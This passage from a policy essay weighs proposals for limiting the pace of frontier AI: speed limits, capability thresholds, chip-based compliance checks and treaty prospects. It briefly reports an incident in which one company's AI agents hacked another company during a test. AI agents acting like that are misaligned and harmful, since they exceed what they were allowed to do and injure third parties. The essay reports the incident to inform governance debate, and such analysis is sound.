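The proposals became more specific in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked Congress for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

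On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A year earlier, Brockman had helped to fund a campaign against state AI laws. His positions are consistent if he wants labs or the federal government to set the rules, but campaigners have reason to ask whether he would still support the limits if they were legally binding.

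OpenAI and Anthropic both want limits but haven't agreed on what to measure. Altman and Brockman of OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score that is lower the better a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of ten. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's scores and offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that a limit based on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

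### Whether anyone could check compliance

Amodei compares a speed limit on AI to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. But American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos without anyone's permission. Satellites can also photograph a data centre, but the photographs don't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Researchers have designed ways to check whether developers comply with limits on AI training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that software built into AI chips should occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in the chips' memory. Developers would keep records that let an inspector confirm how training had produced those weights. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could assemble a large untracked supply. This scheme could enforce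 a cap on the size of training runs, but it would be much less useful for limiting the speed of research, since algorithms improve too.

Inspections need to be more reliable when countries have more to gain by cheating. Suppose a country would gain four times as much from cheating undetected as it would lose if inspectors caught it. Cheating is worth the risk unless inspectors catch it more than 80 per cent of the time. If the possible gain and loss are equal, the figure falls to 50 per cent. This supports Amodei's case for a speed limit. He argues that a country would give up little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". If so, it would also gain little by cheating. A complete ban on superintelligence would need far better inspections, at least if governments believed that secretly building it would let them dominate everyone else.

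The political obstacles to inspections may be harder to overcome than the technical ones. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht accepts that verification has become more feasible but doubts that suspicious governments would trust it. Inspectors might need access to model weights and training methods, which the United States and China increasingly guard as strategic secrets. China would also have to let outsiders examine its supply of chips, including smuggled ones.

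Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But those supervisors normally work for the bank's own country. Washington and Beijing might each suspect the other's preferred evaluators of spying. Even within the United States, according to Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, the evaluators remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies make firm public commitments.

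Companies face the same difficulty as governments. In June 2026 Anthropic declined to call for an immediate pause by a single lab. According to Quartz (2026), it argued that a credible slowdown would require leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check that the others had done so. Nobody has built the means of checking, so a company can sincerely support a slowdown on those terms without ever having to slow down.

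### What the autumn of 2026 can show

The events of September to December are a partial test of the rival explanation. An incident had alarmed governments, the heads of several leading companies wanted a slower pace, and more than thirty countries supported mandatory testing. By 5 December the results were a hotline, a voluntary accord, and the appeals and summits described earlier. If company opposition had been the main obstacle, the change of position at Anthropic and OpenAI should have brought binding rules closer. The White House's refusal still mattered more, which supports the part of the rival explanation that concerns states.

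This evidence from the autumn cannot show what a government would have done if advocates and companies had all made the same demand. The company heads agreed that development should be slower, but they did not jointly ask for a treaty. Altman stressed that progress would continue to be rapid, and Amodei wanted to coordinate with China only "to the extent this is possible". Meta and Nvidia did not want a coordinated slowdown. The safety movement was also divided. In November the Center for AI Safety was campaigning against Anthropic while the company was asking for rules that many safety groups support.

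Three months is also a short trial. Even the landmine treaty, a simple ban among willing governments, took 14 months. In September, *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that experts feared the chance to regulate AI in the United States would end before the November midterm elections. The Democrats won those elections, but the new Congress does not meet until January. A longer trial would be fairer to both explanations, since public concern could fade before Congress acts, or another incident could strengthen it.

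### Two arguments against negotiating a treaty now

Some critics think a treaty would be a mistake even if campaigners could win one. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that the United States leads in AI and will gain the most from it, so it would also lose the most from a binding limit. They expect authoritarian governments either to refuse such limits or to sign and cheat, and then to use the time to catch up with or overtake the United States. They also argue that people disagree even within one country about what a "safe" or "aligned" system is, so nearly 200 countries are unlikely to agree on a definition.

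McBride and Thierer's comparison with nuclear weapons is more persuasive. Nuclear treaties had a clear aim, and the materials were scarce, expensive or hard to move. Advanced AI also requires expensive equipment, but they expect its cost to fall. Inspectors would need deep access to models, data and private code, which McBride and Thierer think companies and governments would refuse. They conclude that the United States should discuss safety with other countries without formally binding itself.

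The argument depends on whether the greater danger comes from a rival's AI or from one's own. Staying ahead gives some protection against a rival's AI. But if developers anywhere could lose control of their systems, the leader is likely to face the problem first, and its lead will help only if it uses the extra time to be careful. McBride and Thierer wrote a year and a half before an American company's agents hacked another company during a test. That incident is a good reason to take the danger of losing control more seriously than they did, but it does not refute their point about cheating.

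Leicht reaches a similar conclusion about treaties for different reasons. He argues that countries do not want an international agreement, and that advocates are mistaken to treat governance as a coordination problem that the right design would solve. The United States can regulate its own companies through state or federal law, and it wants little from other countries on AI. Other governments will hesitate to follow a Chinese proposal because they could lose access to American chips and models. Middle powers have little leverage over the United States or China.

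Governments also disagree about how important AI is. Leicht's example is an American plan that sorted countries into three tiers and gave only the top tier unlimited access to advanced chips. If foreign ministries had understood what was at stake, he would have expected them to bargain furiously over the tiers, but he saw very little bargaining. As governments come to understand AI, they change their priorities, which can undo what junior officials have already negotiated. The EU's AI Act began as technical market regulation and almost failed once AI became a political subject. A treaty that took five years to negotiate could go through several such reversals.

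Events in the autumn of 2026 fit Leicht's account of the great powers better than his account of other countries. He wrote that middle-power governments knew and cared less about AI than the United States and China did. Since then, Finland and Norway have organised 32 states behind a call for control of frontier models. Awareness has therefore grown faster than he expected, but leverage has not grown with it, because the United States did not join the call.

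### Waiting for a crisis

Leicht thinks international rules are possible, but he expects them to come after a shock, when leaders suddenly want the same thing, and to cover only the problem that frightened them. The shock might be a cyberattack, an engineered disease, the spread of dangerous systems to rogue groups, or an arms race that becomes too expensive for the countries winning it. His historical example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Good arguments had not stopped the battleship race after the First World War, but it paused when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships.

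Governments can agree on binding rules quickly after a disaster, but those rules may be narrow. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a binding convention that requires countries to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could cross borders. A broader convention on the safety of nuclear power plants did not follow until 1994. The hotline between Washington and Beijing resembles the notification convention, except that it isn't a treaty. Governments needed only five months to adopt that convention, so the short time since the hacking of Hugging Face does not fully explain why states have no binding duty to report AI incidents. A more likely reason is that the hacking injured nobody.

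Relying on a crisis to motivate a treaty is dangerous because the first major accident could be irreversible, which is also why people fear advanced AI. A treaty would then come too late. Leaders may also act badly under pressure. Leicht warns that angry politicians ignored experts when they wrote the Treaty of Versailles in 1919. Even the 2015 agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme, which was narrower, better prepared and supported by both China and Russia, did not last.

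Leicht therefore wants advocates to prepare short, separate proposals that tired officials could adopt at two in the morning. He also wants more work with likely mediators, such as Switzerland and Qatar, so that they understand the subject before they need to. He admits many advocates will complain that these proposals leave out the danger they fear most. Unity would help in a crisis, even if it cannot produce one. A minister with one night to decide could adopt a reporting duty that every safety group supported, but would have no time to choose between training thresholds that differ by a factor of 10,000.

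### How pressure at home could change what governments want

Voters and organised groups help to determine what governments want, so governments' refusal is not fixed in the way the rival explanation assumes. *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with foreign governments while also needing a deal that legislators and powerful interests at home will accept. If opinion at home shifts, an agreement that was impossible can become acceptable or even attractive. On this view, advocates' division and states' opposition can both be part of the explanation, because a divided movement applies less pressure and a government under little pressure can refuse more easily.

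The American nuclear freeze movement is an encouraging but imperfect example. Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze, but after the huge march of June 1982, the House of Representatives passed a resolution supporting it in 1983. By early 1984 Reagan was speaking much more warmly about arms control, and in December 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of missiles. By then Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in Moscow and was willing to accept inspections, so the protesters cannot take all the credit. The treaty also came five and a half years after the march.

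Trump's record on AI partly supports this reply. Republican senators abandoned the ban on state AI laws in 2025 when it became unpopular, and Trump's language softened between September and the November elections. But public pressure has not yet made him give up anything he wanted to keep. He could also respond to it with more voluntary promises, as he did with the accord.

Leicht also argues that if Americans demanded controls on AI, their government could simply pass a national law, which would satisfy many voters without binding China. Such a law could still lead towards a treaty by changing what companies want. The United States banned most aerosols containing ozone-destroying chemicals in 1978, years before the Montreal Protocol, and American producers later had reason to want foreign competitors under the same restrictions. AI developers that had to obey a speed limit at home would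 have a similar reason to support one abroad, and some of the money now spent opposing AI rules might go to diplomacy instead.

Pressure of this kind works less well in China, where independent groups cannot freely organise national campaigns and citizens cannot vote out the leadership. Scientists and officials have more influence there than marchers, so the dialogues between Chinese and Western researchers may matter more than a petition with a million signatures. If Congress passed Amodei's speed limit in 2027, Anthropic and OpenAI would want their Chinese competitors to obey it too, and the Chinese government would have to decide whether to let foreigners check that they did.
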